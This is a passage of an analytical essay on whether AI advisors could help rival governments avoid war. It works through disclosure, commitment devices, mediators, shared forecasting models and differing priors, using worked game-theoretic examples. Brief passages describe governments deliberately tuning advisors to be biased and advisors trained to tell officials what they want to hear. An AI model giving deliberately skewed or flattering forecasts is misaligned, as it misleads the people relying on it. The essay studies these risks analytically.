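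Suppose D's chance of winning is equally likely to be 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7. D can prove the true figure without any loss, and S offers more the stronger it thinks D is. If D always kept quiet, S would assume the average, 0.55, so D would prove its strength at 0.6 or 0.7. Silence would then mean 0.4 or 0.5, and S would assume 0.45, so D would prove its strength at 0.5 too. At 0.4, D has nothing to gain from proof, so S concludes from silence that the figure is 0.4. S therefore learns D's strength in every case without forcing D to reveal it.

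The argument fails if S isn't sure that D could prove its strength. Suppose that half the time D has no safe or convincing way to do so, whatever its strength. If D stays quiet, it may then be strong but lack proof. If D reveals its figure only when it has proof and the figure is 0.6 or 0.7, the average over the remaining cases is about 0.52. A D at 0.5 now does better by staying quiet. If D is at 0.7 but has no proof, S will estimate its figure at about 0.52, an error large enough to make S offer too little.

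Disclosure can also fail because proving one fact reveals another. DiGiovanni and Clifton add a vulnerable spot to Slantchev and Tarar's model, in which one country makes an offer to a rival of unknown strength. Country 2's army may be weak or strong, and the country has a vulnerable spot in one of two places. Country 1 could make a sneak attack on either place, but it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one, so it doesn't attack if both places are equally likely. Inspectors sent to assess the army would also find the vulnerable spot. A strong country 2 therefore refuses the inspection that would have proved its strength, and if country 1 thinks it unlikely enough that country 2 is strong, there is a war.

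In the air defense example, the strong side has the most to lose by speaking, so a silent government could have either nothing to show or a decisive advantage. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2009) shows that a strong government may also act weak. In its model, S can prepare more thoroughly for war after talks break down, but the extra preparation is worth its cost only against a strong D. Suppose preparing costs S 0.1 and lowers a strong D's chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.5, but a weak D's only from 0.3 to 0.25. S will then prepare only if it thinks D is strong with probability above 1/3. A strong D sometimes makes a bold demand, which reveals its strength and risks war. At other times it makes the same modest demand as a weak D, giving up the chance of a better deal but gaining the advantage of surprise if war comes anyway.

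Slantchev wanted to explain China's entry into the Korean War in 1950. China wanted to stop American forces from uniting Korea by force, so it had reason to make its preparations obvious. Instead it moved over 300,000 troops into North Korea along mountain roads, hiding them by day from American aircraft. In late November, American commanders thought that the more than 440,000 troops under UN command faced at most about 70,000 Chinese. They launched an offensive, and the Chinese counterattack shattered it. Showing its army earlier might have let China deter the offensive, but it would also have exposed the troops to air attack. American officials had treated the lack of visible preparation as evidence that China was unlikely to intervene, as the unraveling argument implies they should.

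A strong government may benefit from giving up an advantage. In the model of *Signaling strength with handicaps* (2022), a strong state shows its strength by deliberately reducing its own effectiveness in combat, which a weak state can't copy because it would fight too poorly with the handicap. The handicap lowers the risk of war without lowering the strong state's demands. A government with ten ways into its rival's networks might reveal one of them as a similar signal, since a government with only one would lose its access by doing the same.

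### What an advisor could work out for itself

A superintelligent advisor could infer a rival's military secrets from indirect evidence. An army buys fuel, food and spare parts, its suppliers hire workers, prices move, and soldiers write home. Each trace reveals little on its own, but the advisor could combine millions of them and notice when they don't fit the official story. With today's satellites and enough attention, it would probably have found the 300,000 Chinese troops hidden in the Korean mountains in 1950.

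The other side would have an equally capable advisor, which could work out what evidence its rival looks for and help to remove or fake it. The gains in detection and concealment seem unlikely to cancel out for every kind of secret. An armored division leaves many kinds of traces, and a government that wants to hide it has to deal with all of them, while its rival needs only a few that survive. A flaw in a rival's software, a cracked code or the choice of a landing site may exist only in a few files and a few people's heads. The advisors would therefore help most in finding large physical forces and in hiding secret knowledge. Because such knowledge tends to lose its value once revealed, the remaining secrets would be the ones that governments were least willing to share.

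Appearances can mislead even experts. Holmes recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak's point that Soviet warships looked formidable because they carried their missiles and antennas on deck, while American ships carried better missiles below deck. Luttwak called advanced weapons "black boxes" in peacetime because outsiders cannot be sure how well they work. Holmes adds that the owner may not know either, since a weapon too secret to use in realistic exercises may perform worse than expected in battle.

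A rival's past behavior is also a poor guide to its best secrets. Axelrod (1979) studied when to use a means of surprise, such as a cracked code or a double agent, given that using it risks revealing it. A government may do best to save it for a more important occasion. An advisor that saw D use no secret advantage in several minor crises could not conclude that D had none. D might be saving it for a major war, where the advisor would most need an accurate forecast.

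Secrecy can also make a government too confident in its own forecast. In the Second World War, Germany kept trusting its Enigma cipher machine while Britain read its messages, and the CIA's *Ultra and the Walker Case* gives wishful thinking as one possible reason. The United States made a similar mistake with the naval communications that John Walker's spy ring sold to the Soviets until the FBI arrested him in 1985. An advisor without patriotic feelings should do better. In the air defense example, if D's advisor saw a 30 percent chance that S had already found and quietly repaired the flaw, it would lower its estimate of D's chances from 0.7 to 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.61. With S's estimate at 0.4, the optimism gap would fall to 0.21, still slightly too large for a deal.

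### AI capability as a secret

Satellites can photograph data centers, and analysts can use their size and power supply to estimate how much computing they could do. But the photographs don't show which algorithms run inside. Two governments with the same number of chips could have AI systems of very different ability if one had found a much better way to train them. Outsiders also can't test a developer's best system if the developer keeps it for internal use. A well-placed spy could learn more than satellites can, but neither government could count on having one.

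Suppose S knows exactly how many chips D has but not whether D's algorithms are better than its own. D's chance of winning is 0.7 if they are better and 0.5 if they are not. War costs each side 0.1. This is the same problem as the offer to a strong or weak D, with a threshold k of 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.5. S will therefore risk the low offer if it thinks the probability that D has better algorithms is at most 0.5, and war will follow whenever D does have them.

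An algorithm is harder to reveal safely than a software flaw. A rival that learns of a flaw can only remove D's advantage, but a rival that learns of a better algorithm can also use it. D could demonstrate what its system does without revealing how it works, as the United States did with stealth. But a demonstration shows only that the system is at least as good as what was demonstrated. It can help a government look strong, but it can't reassure a rival that fears the government is holding back something better.

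The advisors are also part of this secret. The optimistic argument assumes that they are equally capable, but a government can't check this without inspecting its rival's advisor, whose code and training may be among the things the rival most wants to protect. If each government thought its own advisor was probably better, each would have a reason to give the other's forecast less weight, even if the two advisors were equally good.

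### Revealing a secret on condition

D keeps quiet about the flaw because S would repair it and then offer less. D could reveal the flaw if it were sure that S would first bind itself to generous terms. The forum contributor who argued in 2017 that rational agents never fight had this kind of arrangement in mind, and DiGiovanni and Clifton worked out a general version.

In one game-theoretic model, each side submits a device, such as a computer program, that acts on its behalf. The device can examine the other side's device and decide what to disclose and what to do. In one equilibrium, each device discloses its side's private information and carries out an agreed plan if the other device is the agreed one. Otherwise it discloses nothing and punishes the other side. Neither side gains by submitting a different device, because it would be punished without learning the other side's secret.

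They prove that this arrangement can support any physically possible outcome in which each side does at least as well, on average over the secrets the other might hold, as it could guarantee itself if the other tried to minimize its payoff. Some of these outcomes waste nothing on war. An earlier theorem by Françoise Forges covered similar devices that could not verify secrets. It allowed only outcomes in which no side would gain by lying about itself, which ruled out some peaceful outcomes.

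In the earlier example from Slantchev and Tarar, D's chance of winning is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.4, and S gets 0.45 on average from its low offer. D could instead prove its strength to one of these devices, which would already have committed S to offer 0.6 to a strong D and 0.3 to a weak one. D would get as much as before in both cases, S's average would rise to 0.55, and there would be no war. S could add a little to both offers so that D gains as well. In the air defense example, D would reveal the flaw only to a device that had bound S to concede, say, 0.65. S would keep 0.35, which is more than the 0.2 it would get from a war that it wrongly expects to do well in.

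The result depends on strong assumptions:

- Each side can prove its private information and can't fake it.
- Each device can read the other's, and both sides have to do what their devices decide.
- The two sides share a prior about what each might be hiding.
- Both trust a common source of randomness, for plans that involve chance.

D could realistically prove some secrets, for example by demonstrating a software flaw or letting inspectors count its missiles. Proving that no secret alliance exists is much harder, and D could change a war plan an hour after showing it. The assumption that each side can bind itself is the hardest to meet here. DiGiovanni and Clifton have in mind agents that are computer programs, while an advisor only recommends. S could read the code of D's advisor to learn what it will propose, but D's leaders could still overrule it. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that present-day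 institutions and AI systems lack the transparency and ability to commit that their result requires, and they present the result as an ideal standard.

Even two programs face a circular problem, because each one's decision depends on the other's. DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by letting each program simulate the other, with a small probability ε at each step that it cooperates without checking. This ends the chain of simulations, and the programs still cooperate with others that behave the same way, even if their code differs. However, a cheat could exploit the unchecked cooperation to gain up to about 2 percent of the largest payoff in the game when ε is 0.01. A program may also disclose its secret to a cheat that it then punishes, which is serious if the secret could decide a war.

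Reading a rival's code could reveal its secrets before any commitment device had approved their disclosure. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest a sealed box in which copies of the two AI systems inspect each other's full code. The copies can report only the commitment devices' decisions, and the box deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out anything that the other side's device withheld. To trust the box, the governments would need to agree on who built it and make sure that nothing else could leave it, such as a message hidden in the timing of the reports. Two AI systems trained separately might also fail to understand each other's commitments, so the developers would have to cooperate long before a crisis.

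The theorem shows only that a peaceful equilibrium exists. Other equilibria exist too, and two devices that enforce different fair divisions would punish each other.

### A mediator that hears both sides

A mediator can work without proof or binding commitments from the two governments. In the model in *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015), each side privately tells the mediator whether it is strong or weak, and may lie. The mediator knows nothing else about them and can't enforce anything. It either recommends a division of what they are disputing, which each side can refuse, or gives up, which leads to war.

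Suppose each side is strong with probability 0.6, and war destroys a fifth of the prize. Two evenly matched sides each expect 0.4 of the prize from a war. A strong side expects 0.7 against a weak one, which expects 0.1. An equal split won't always keep the peace, because a strong side that doesn't know its rival's type expects 0.52 from fighting (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.7), more than the 0.5 it would get from the split. With these numbers, the mediator that makes war least likely responds as follows.

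| What the two sides tell the mediator | The mediator's response |
|---|---|
| Both say they are weak | Recommends an equal split |
| One says strong, the other weak | Gives the strong side 0.7 two times in three, and recommends an equal split one time in three |
| Both say they are strong | Recommends an equal split four times in nine, and gives up five times in nine |

Giving up removes a weak side's incentive to lie. A weak side that claims to be strong might get 0.7 from a weak rival, but it risks a war with a strong one. With these odds, it expects 0.42 whether it lies or tells the truth.

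The equal splits in the middle row protect a weak side that has admitted its weakness to the mediator. A strong side that knew its rival was weak would accept nothing less than 0.7. When the mediator recommends an equal split, the strong side can't tell whether its rival is weak or strong. It puts the chance that its rival is weak at 1/3, so it expects a war to be worth 0.5 and can accept the split. The weak side puts the chance that its rival is strong at 1/3. Because the mediator hides each side's strength from the other, both give the strong side a 0.625 chance of winning, when the true figure is 0.875.

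War breaks out 20 percent of the time, only when both sides are strong and the mediator gives up. If the two sides exchanged the same information openly and honestly, a strong side would always get 0.7 against a weak one. Lying would then be more tempting, so talks between two strong sides would have to collapse five times in six to deter it, and war would break out 30 percent of the time. An arbitrator with the power to impose terms would do no better than the mediator. It would give a strong side about 0.63 against a weak one, and both sides would learn each other's strength from the award. Hörner and colleagues prove in general for their model that an arbitrator and a mediator do equally well.

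The mediator has to give up when its rules require it, even though it knows that war will follow and that two strong sides would accept an equal split. If the two sides expect it to keep trying instead, weak ones will lie about their strength, and Hörner and colleagues concede that mediation may then be no better than direct talks. A machine that follows a published program might be more believable than a diplomat when it says it will give up. Mediation also has no advantage over direct talks in a model by Fey and Ramsay in which governments hide their costs of war instead of their strength.

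Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, tested the idea with a computer as the mediator. Pairs of subjects with secret strengths had to divide a resource. Some pairs sent messages to each other, while others sent them to a computer that they knew was running the program theory recommends. People were more honest with the computer, especially in admitting weakness, but they did not reach agreement more often.

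One reason is that even a little lying can undermine the arrangement. In the example, a strong side offered an equal split is exactly indifferent between accepting and fighting. If one weak side in twenty claimed to be strong, the chance that the rival was weak would rise from 0.333 to 0.337, and a strong side would do slightly better to fight. In the experiment, subjects rejected fewer recommendations than this reasoning implies, but enough to cancel the benefit of mediation. The same program also has other equilibria with less honesty and more war. Subjects were not choosing at random, since two thirds of the weak ones lost 5 percent or less by their mistakes, but these small mistakes were enough to cause many more conflicts.

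Superintelligent advisors would presumably make fewer such mistakes, so the experiment is weak evidence about them. Multiple equilibria are a harder problem, because even a very clever advisor may do best to lie if it expects its rival to lie. In the mediator's favor, Casella and colleagues cite a model by Meirowitz and colleagues. It suggests that a mediator who conceals the rival's strength does not encourage governments to build up their forces beforehand, as other kinds of peace talks can.

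### A shared model that returns one number

The two governments might ask for the forecast itself instead of a recommendation. They could build a forecasting model together, each enter its secrets, and receive only the probability that D would win. DiGiovanni and Clifton mention secure multi-party computation, a set of cryptographic methods that let several parties compute a result from their private inputs without showing them to each other. These methods could in principle run the model without revealing either government's secrets to the other or to a third party. The governments would also have to agree on the model, including the prior built into it.

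Cryptography keeps the inputs secret but doesn't check that they are true. Under the rule from Fey and Ramsay's bargaining game, D's chance of winning is 1/2 plus a quarter of the difference between the two strengths. Suppose D's strength is 0.6 and S's is 0.4, so D's true chance is 0.55. If D enters 0.8, the model returns 0.6. S believes this estimate, while D can correct for its own lie and recover the true 0.55. D therefore loses no accuracy by lying, and it gets a larger share if the treaty is based on the estimate. To prevent this, the governments would need inspectors or tamper-proof sensors to certify the inputs, or a rule like the mediator's that sometimes ends the talks when both sides claim to be strong.

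The output also reveals secrets, because each government knows what it entered and can work backwards. If D truthfully enters 0.8 and the model returns 0.6, D can calculate that S's strength is exactly 0.4, as with the loaded dice. Rounding the output reveals less. If the model reports only the nearest tenth, D learns only that S's strength is between 0.2 and 0.6. Both governments' estimates must then lie between 0.55 and 0.65, so the optimism gap can't exceed 0.1, and a combined cost of war of 0.2 leaves room for a deal. The model must be limited to one run, though, because a government that could try different inputs would soon narrow the range.

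Rounding doesn't protect secrets with large effects. In the example of the jammer and the missiles, the model would return 0 or 1, and each side would learn from it which frequency the other had chosen. In the air defense example, S expects 0.4 and the model returns 0.7, so S learns that it has overlooked something that shifts the estimate by 0.3, though not what the flaw is. S can then have its own advisor work out which weaknesses could make that much difference, and a better advisor would uncover more of the secret even though D revealed only a number.

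The governments could sign the treaty before running the model and let its output set the terms, so that S could not use what it learned to get a better deal. D would receive 0.7 of the prize, and S would start looking for the flaw. Once S repaired it, D's chance of winning would fall back to 0.4, and S would have good reason to reopen the treaty.

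## Different priors

Even if the two governments gave both advisors every file, the advisors could be sure of reaching the same forecast only if they had the same prior. In the river crossing example, different priors alone led two advisors to forecasts of 0.75 and 0.43. If each worked for the side it favored, the optimism gap would be 0.32, and neither would have any more information to share that could close it.

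### Whether rational agents can start from different priors

Under Harsanyi's principle, which Aumann adopted, two rational people can't have different priors, so any difference between their beliefs must come from something that one has seen and the other hasn't.

No two people have ever had the same information, so a defender of Harsanyi's view can always attribute a disagreement to some difference in upbringing. AI systems could come closer to having the same information, because a developer could give two models exactly the same texts in the same order. But their forecasts would also depend on their priors. In Aumann's coin example, a person who sees one head puts the chance of another at 2/3, which is correct if every possible bias of the coin was equally likely beforehand. Statisticians also use a prior that gives more weight to heavily biased coins, and with that prior the answer is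 3/4. Both priors are standard ways of representing ignorance about the coin. Harsanyi's view requires that only one prior be rational, but it supplies no formula for finding it.

Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists treat tastes and probabilities so differently. In Leonard Savage's standard theory of rational choice, a person's choices reveal both how much they value each outcome and how likely they think it is. Economists accept that one person prefers tea and another coffee without attributing the difference to information, but they rarely accept differences in probabilities this way.

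In *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, Gul (1998) objects to the idea of a prior stage. A model with states and partitions could simply represent what people believe now, including what they believe about each other's beliefs. In that case they never held the prior, so it is meaningless to say they shared it. Or the model could describe a real earlier stage, a reading Gul calls "distinctively non-Bayesian". In *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, Bonanno and Nehring (1996) address the same difficulty and look for versions of the assumption that make sense without an earlier stage.

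This objection is weaker for some AI advisors than for people. If two governments bought copies of the same trained model and each gave its copy its own secret files, there would have been a real moment, before the copies received the files, when both had the same beliefs. Advisors that the governments trained separately would have no such moment in their past.

The two governments would also struggle to find out whether their advisors shared a prior. Suppose two agents in a finite model have different priors but agree on which states are possible. For any finite number of levels, some other model with a common prior matches each agent's beliefs, their beliefs about the other's beliefs, and so on up to that level. An inspector who checked ten levels of the advisors' beliefs therefore could not tell whether they shared a prior.

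### Hanson's argument from origins

In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, Hanson (2006) grants that different priors are logically possible and asks what an agent must believe about itself to keep a prior that differs from others'. Someone who learned that an experimenter had adjusted her brain to make her certain that fleas sing would have good reason to drop the belief. Hanson thinks the same may be true of someone who is more optimistic than his sister only because of random differences in their genes.

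In the usual models, all the agents know everyone's priors from the start, so they can't ask how those priors might have been different. Hanson adds an earlier stage at which an imagined "pre-agent" doesn't yet know which priors it and the others will receive. The pre-agent has its own probabilities, which he calls a pre-prior, q. He then requires that learning which priors everyone received should lead the pre-agent to the beliefs that its own prior contains. If agent i receives the prior p_i, then for any event E

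q_i(E | p_1, p_2, ..., p_N) = p_i(E)

Hanson calls this condition pre-rationality. It links one agent's beliefs to each other, and two agents' pre-priors can differ.

Under this condition, an agent must believe that it would have received a different prior only if the odds had really been different. It must also believe that, once it knows its own prior, the others' priors give it no further evidence about the event. Each agent therefore has to think that its own prior reflects the real odds in a way that the others' don't.

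The earlier example of drones and tanks shows how demanding pre-rationality is. A has the drones, both sides know everything about each other's forces, and A's advisor puts A's chances at 0.7 while B's advisor puts them at 0.3. If A's advisor imagines that the two advisors had received each other's priors, pre-rationality requires it to put A's chances at 0.3 in that case. So it must believe that drones would have been worse weapons if its own ministry had preferred tanks. This is hard to believe if the ministry's preference for drones came from an old budget fight between the air force and the army. The advisor should then give A the same chance with or without the swap, which is possible only if the two priors agree about A's chances.

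Hanson gives the example of two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. Neither can attribute the disagreement to inherited temperament, because the rules of genetic inheritance have nothing to do with the size of the universe.

An AI advisor could know far more about its origins than an astronomer knows about their own. Its developers' records might list the texts it learned from, the people who graded its answers and the reasons for each choice. If the records showed that the ministry had left out every war game that the tanks won, the advisor could hardly believe that its prior was reliable, and could correct for the omission.

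An advisor would find it hard to compare its prior with its rival's. Each might learn that its own developers had tested hundreds of versions on past battles and kept the best. It would then know that its own prior came from a careful process, but would have to guess about the other's. In Hanson's framework this is a difference in information, which the advisors could remove by exchanging training records. Those records could also reveal how to build the advisors, so the governments would probably keep them secret.

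An advisor might also answer that a foolish ministry would have given it foolish beliefs, and that this is no reason to doubt the beliefs it has. This answer violates pre-rationality, because the advisor refuses to accept the beliefs it would have had in the imagined case. But the answer also sounds sensible, which some readers may take as a reason to doubt the condition. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, a forum post that takes the argument seriously, calls the condition "not clearly right". The condition also doesn't determine what an advisor should change when its beliefs violate it. The advisor could lower its confidence in drones, or it could decide that the ministry's preference for drones was evidence in their favor.

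Hanson gives advisors that agree about their origins a strong reason to share a prior, but he doesn't identify which prior. His argument also doesn't require governments to build advisors that would follow it.

### Whether different priors explain wars

Political scientists have argued over whether different priors belong in an explanation of war. *Bargaining and the Nature of War* (Smith and Stam 2004) models two nations with different priors about which would win if they fought to a decisive end. They bargain during a war that follows a random walk, a series of chance steps toward one side's victory or the other's. Disputes that follow a long war are less likely to lead to fighting than disputes that follow a short one. If fighting breaks out again, it tends to be shorter when the previous war was longer and more costly. Both results fit the idea that the two sides learn about the odds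 from battles.

In their comment *The Common Priors Assumption*, Fey and Ramsay (2005) objected that the model did not explain why nations' priors differ, which was the part that most needed explaining. They argued that saying nations fight because their priors differ is much like saying they fight because they like to. They also thought it unnecessary to drop the assumption of a common prior, because rational governments that share one can see the same event and still disagree.

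One of their examples has six equally likely states, and country A would win a war in states 1 and 2. Both countries have watched a new weapon being used in another war. The true state is 2. A can't tell it from state 6, so it puts its chances at 1/2. B can't tell it from states 5 and 6, so it puts A's chances at 1/3 and its own at 2/3. Both then learn that the state is not 6. A becomes certain that it will win, while B raises its estimate of A's chances to 1/2. The optimism gap grows from 1/6 to 1/2. Both countries started from the same prior and interpreted the news correctly, but it left much less room for a deal.

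In another of their examples, the countries first agree that A's chances of winning are 1/3. Both then learn that one of the possible states of the world is false. A's forecast stays at 1/3, and B now puts A's chances at 1/2. They disagree here too, but each country rates its own chances lower than its rival does, so a deal becomes easier.

Fey and Ramsay count education, culture, life experience and the advice a leader receives as information, and ask what else different priors could represent. Smith and Stam (2006) reply in *Divergent Beliefs in “Bargaining and the Nature of War”* that their approach is a useful way to study how rational rivals who disagree might settle during a war.

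The dispute over what counts as a prior is partly about labels for human leaders, but the label affects what AI advisors do. If A's advisor treats its training texts as information, it should assume that B's advisor learned something from texts it hasn't read, and move its forecast toward B's. If it treats the result of its training as a prior, and believes that B's advisor has no facts it lacks, it should keep its forecast. Training a neural network mixes the two, because the texts and the starting settings shape the same numbers. How far an advisor moves its forecast when it hears a rival's would therefore depend partly on how its developers built it.

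### Priors about each other

Two advisors could agree exactly on who would win and still have different priors about each other. In *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, Clifton (2020) considers AI agents that different developers release to act on their behalf, and treats the choice of an agent's design as a move in a game among the developers. The standard solution to a game with private information assumes that the players share a prior about that information. Clifton sees no reason why separately built agents would share one, and calls this the prior selection problem. The agents might even disagree about what game they are playing.

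His example is a threat. Suppose D demands something worth 0.2 to S and threatens an attack in which S would lose 0.5. D may have bound itself to carry out the threat, or it may be unable to bind itself. If S refuses, only a D that has bound itself will attack. S loses 0.2 if it gives in, and its expected loss if it refuses is 0.5 times the probability that D is committed, so it gives in when it puts that probability above 0.4. A D that can commit will make the threat only if it expects S to give in, which depends on what D thinks S believes.

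| Probability S gives to D being committed | What D thinks that probability is | What happens when D can commit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | D makes no threat |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | D makes the threat and S gives in |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | D makes no threat |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | D makes the threat, S refuses and D attacks |

D carries out the threat only in the last case, when D overestimates how credible S finds the threat. This is the worst outcome for both. If the two shared a prior, D would know what S believed, and this case could never occur. D would attack in this case even if both advisors put its chances in a full war at exactly 0.5, so the attack doesn't depend on the optimism gap.

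The advisors also could not count on observation to correct the mistake, because private information is one of the hardest things to learn by watching a rival. D's advisor might be unsure what S believes and decide that the risk was too great, but then it would need a prior about S's prior.

The two governments might ask their advisors to state their probabilities and use the average. If the honest answers are 0.3 from S and 0.6 from D, the average is 0.45, which is above 0.4, so S would have to give in. S would do better to state 0, which lowers the average to 0.3 and removes the threat. D would do better to state 1. If both do this, the average is 0.5 whatever they believe.

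Clifton suggests that the principals agree beforehand on a formula that uses only data both sides have observed, so that neither can change the result by lying about its beliefs. They would choose a loss function, which measures how badly a probability fits the data, and adopt the probability with the smallest loss. Suppose S and D have both seen other countries refuse 20 of D's ultimatums, and D carried out 6 of them. If the loss is the squared error, the best fit is 6/20, or 0.3. Both advisors would use 0.3, and D would know that its threat would fail.

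The best fit depends on the loss formula, though. With absolute error instead of squared error, the best fit to the same record would be 0, because D carried out fewer than half of its threats. The governments would also have to decide whether to count ultimatums to much weaker countries. Both choices would be easier to make years before a crisis, when neither government yet knew which options would favor it.

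Although a belief should normally change only when the evidence does, Clifton argues that an agent of limited rationality may have many reasonable priors to choose from, especially if its "beliefs" are some complicated property of a neural network. Rivals who chose among them by agreement would then sacrifice little accuracy. But S must act on the agreed number. If the formula gives 0.6 while S's advisor privately believes 0.3, S will be tempted to refuse, and if it does, D, relying on the formula, will attack. The governments would therefore need some way to bind themselves to the agreed number, at least in the most dangerous crises. Clifton also suggests two more thorough alternatives, in which the principals coordinate the whole design of their agents or build a single agent together. Rivals that want an advisor loyal to them alone would probably refuse to share one.

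### Agreement without a common prior

Some limits on disagreement remain even without a common prior. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* aims to show that it is a mistake to think "anything can happen" without one. The game theorist Ziv Hellman introduced a measure called prior distance, ν, of how far two agents are from sharing a prior. When each agent has a single prior, ν is the sum, over all states, of the absolute difference between their probabilities. In the river crossing example, the agents' prior probabilities that D wins are 0.5 and 0.2. These differ by 0.3, as do their probabilities that D loses, so ν is 0.6.

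Two priors at distance ν differ by at most ν/2 on the probability of any event. The optimism gap before any evidence arrives is therefore at most ν/2, so if the combined cost of war is 0.16, a deal is possible whenever ν is at most 0.32.

Evidence can turn a small difference in priors into a large disagreement. Suppose both advisors give a 2 percent chance to a sudden crisis in which both armies mobilize at once. Each thinks its own side would have a 75 percent chance of winning in that crisis, and they agree about everything else. The prior distance is only 0.02, and the optimism gap in peacetime is 0.01. If the crisis happens, the gap rises to 0.5. Two governments could compare their advisors' forecasts for years and find them almost identical, because the advisors disagree only about a situation that has not yet come up.

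Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, asks how long agents without a common prior would need to talk to reach agreement. His model is meant for people and AI systems trying to agree about goals, but it also fits two advisors trying to agree on a forecast. The advisors exchange forecasts as before, but after each round a procedure checks whether a single prior could have produced both advisors' current beliefs. If so, they adopt that prior and continue with Aaronson's method.

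Advisors who began with different priors can still hold beliefs that fit a single common prior, as a case with three states shows. Advisor 1 can't tell state 1 from state 2 and thinks state 1 is twice as likely. Advisor 2 can't tell state 2 from state 3 and thinks state 3 is three times as likely. A prior of 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2 fits both. The same construction works for any other odds they might hold, because the two pairs of states share only state 2. Hellman and Samet studied which patterns of information have this property, and Nayebi builds on their results.

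In the drone example no such prior exists. Both advisors consider the same states possible but give them opposite odds, 7 to 3 and 3 to 7. Nayebi's proof relies on the idea that whenever two agents disagree, some message will surprise one of them and rule out states it had thought possible. But each of these advisors already knows what the other will announce, and neither has private facts to reveal. They could talk forever without agreeing, so his guarantee can't cover them.

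Where the method does work, it can be very slow. Aaronson's limit doesn't depend on the number of states, but Nayebi's, for two agents and one question, is of the order of

D + 1/(ε²δ²)

where D is the number of possible states. With ε at 0.05 and δ at 0.1, the second term is 40,000, ten times Aaronson's figure and still manageable. The first term is the problem. Forty yes-or-no facts about the two armies allow about 1.1 trillion states. If each message took a twentieth of a second, that many would take more than 1,700 years. Advisors that were willing to state the forty facts outright would need only 40 bits.

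The limit on the number of messages doesn't depend on ν, but some of the minimum costs in Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, do. One of them covers methods in which no single bit can change the odds by more than a fixed factor and the agents first construct a common prior. For a fixed number of agents and questions, the worst cases then need a number of bits of the order of

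Dν + log(1/ε)

In the forty-fact example, this is about 110 billion bits if ν is 0.1 and about 11 billion if ν is 0.01. The number falls in proportion as the priors get closer, but with this many states it remains very large. A wider class of methods only has to bring the agents' beliefs closer together than a set fraction of their initial distance. For these methods, ν is at most 1 in this result and isn't multiplied by the number of states, so it can add very little. Both results concern the hardest questions, and ordinary ones might need far fewer bits. Nayebi assumes sincere agents throughout and notes that strategic misreporting can only make agreement harder.

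### What would shape the advisors' priors

The easiest way for two advisors to have similar priors is to learn from similar material. Both governments can get most published writing about war, including histories, memoirs, weapons manuals and the journals of other countries' armies. Developers who use similar training methods on similar texts should produce advisors with similar priors, and researchers can measure how similar the advisors' forecasts are. The priors would be even closer if the two governments started from the same commercial model or secretly copied each other's models.

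Some differences would survive because each general staff has its own archive of exercises, failed operations and assessments of the enemy, and would want its advisor to learn from them. In Fey and Ramsay's terms this is private information, but an advisor trained on the archive might be unable to separate what it learned there from the rest of its judgment, or to explain its forecast to a rival that had never seen it. National doctrine could have a similar effect. An army that has planned for fifty years around rapid armored attack will have produced thousands of studies that assume it works, and officers trained in the same doctrine might grade the advisor's answers. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2006), in *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World*, use a formal model to examine whether enough shared evidence would remove such differences.

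A government might also make its advisor optimistic on purpose. Suppose the true odds are even, war costs each side 0.1, and the two sides split the bargaining range down the middle. With accurate advisors, the range for D's share runs from 0.4 to 0.6, and each side gets 0.5. Suppose D then trains its advisor to estimate D's chance of winning at 0.65, lets S see this, and lets the advisor decide whether to accept an offer. D will refuse anything below 0.55, so the range shrinks to 0.55 to 0.6 and D gets 0.575, though S can do the same with its own advisor.

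| | S's advisor is accurate | S's advisor is tuned to 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| D's advisor is accurate | D gets 0.5, S gets 0.5 | D gets 0.425, S gets 0.575 |
| D's advisor is tuned to 0.65 | D gets 0.575, S gets 0.425 | War, worth 0.4 to each |

This is a game of chicken. Each government does best if it alone tunes its advisor, but if both do, the optimism gap is 0.3 and they fight. Once S has visibly tuned its advisor, D does better by keeping an accurate one and accepting 0.425, so each government has a reason to tune first.

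The advantage depends on S knowing what D has done. If D tunes its advisor in secret, S will offer the usual 0.5, D's advisor will refuse it, and the resulting war will be worth 0.4 to D. A government that wants leverage therefore has to show its rival that its own advisor is biased. If its officials merely rewarded the advisor for saying what they hoped to hear, the government would have no reason to reveal the bias and might not know about it.

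## Different evidence and the small number of past wars

Two advisors that start from different priors might still reach the same forecast if they study enough of the same evidence. Economists usually defend the common prior assumption by arguing that people who live through the same events should learn the same lessons from them, whatever they believed at first.

### When shared evidence works

In the river crossing example, two advisors put D's chances at 0.5 and 0.2 before they read the report. Suppose they watch a series of exercises instead, and still agree that an army good enough to win succeeds in 60 percent of crossings, while a losing army succeeds in 20 percent. Each success multiplies each advisor's odds that D wins by 3, and each failure halves them. After ten exercises with six successes, the forecasts are 0.98 and 0.92. After twenty with twelve successes, both are above 0.99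 and differ by less than 0.002.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem of this kind in 1962. Suppose two agents with different priors watch the same endless stream of data, and neither gives zero probability to anything the other thinks possible. Then, as QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains, the probabilities they give to everything that could still happen in the stream become arbitrarily close. Statisticians call this merging. In his one-line summary of the theorem in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, Parmigiani (2012) cautions that the agents must be "not too opinionated".

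The condition can hold in only one direction. Suppose S's advisor is certain that drones can't get past S's jammers, while D's advisor thinks there is an even chance that they can. No report will change the mind of S's advisor, because it starts with a probability of zero that the drones can get through, and updating only multiplies that zero by another number. S's advisor expects D's advisor to agree eventually, because D's advisor allows that the jammers may work. D's advisor thinks there is an even chance that the drones can get through, in which case S's advisor will never accept it.

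A careful developer could satisfy the condition by making sure that an advisor never gave any theory a probability of zero. But merging covers only predictions about the data, and governments bargaining over a province need to know what the data imply about a war that hasn't happened.

### One report, two readings

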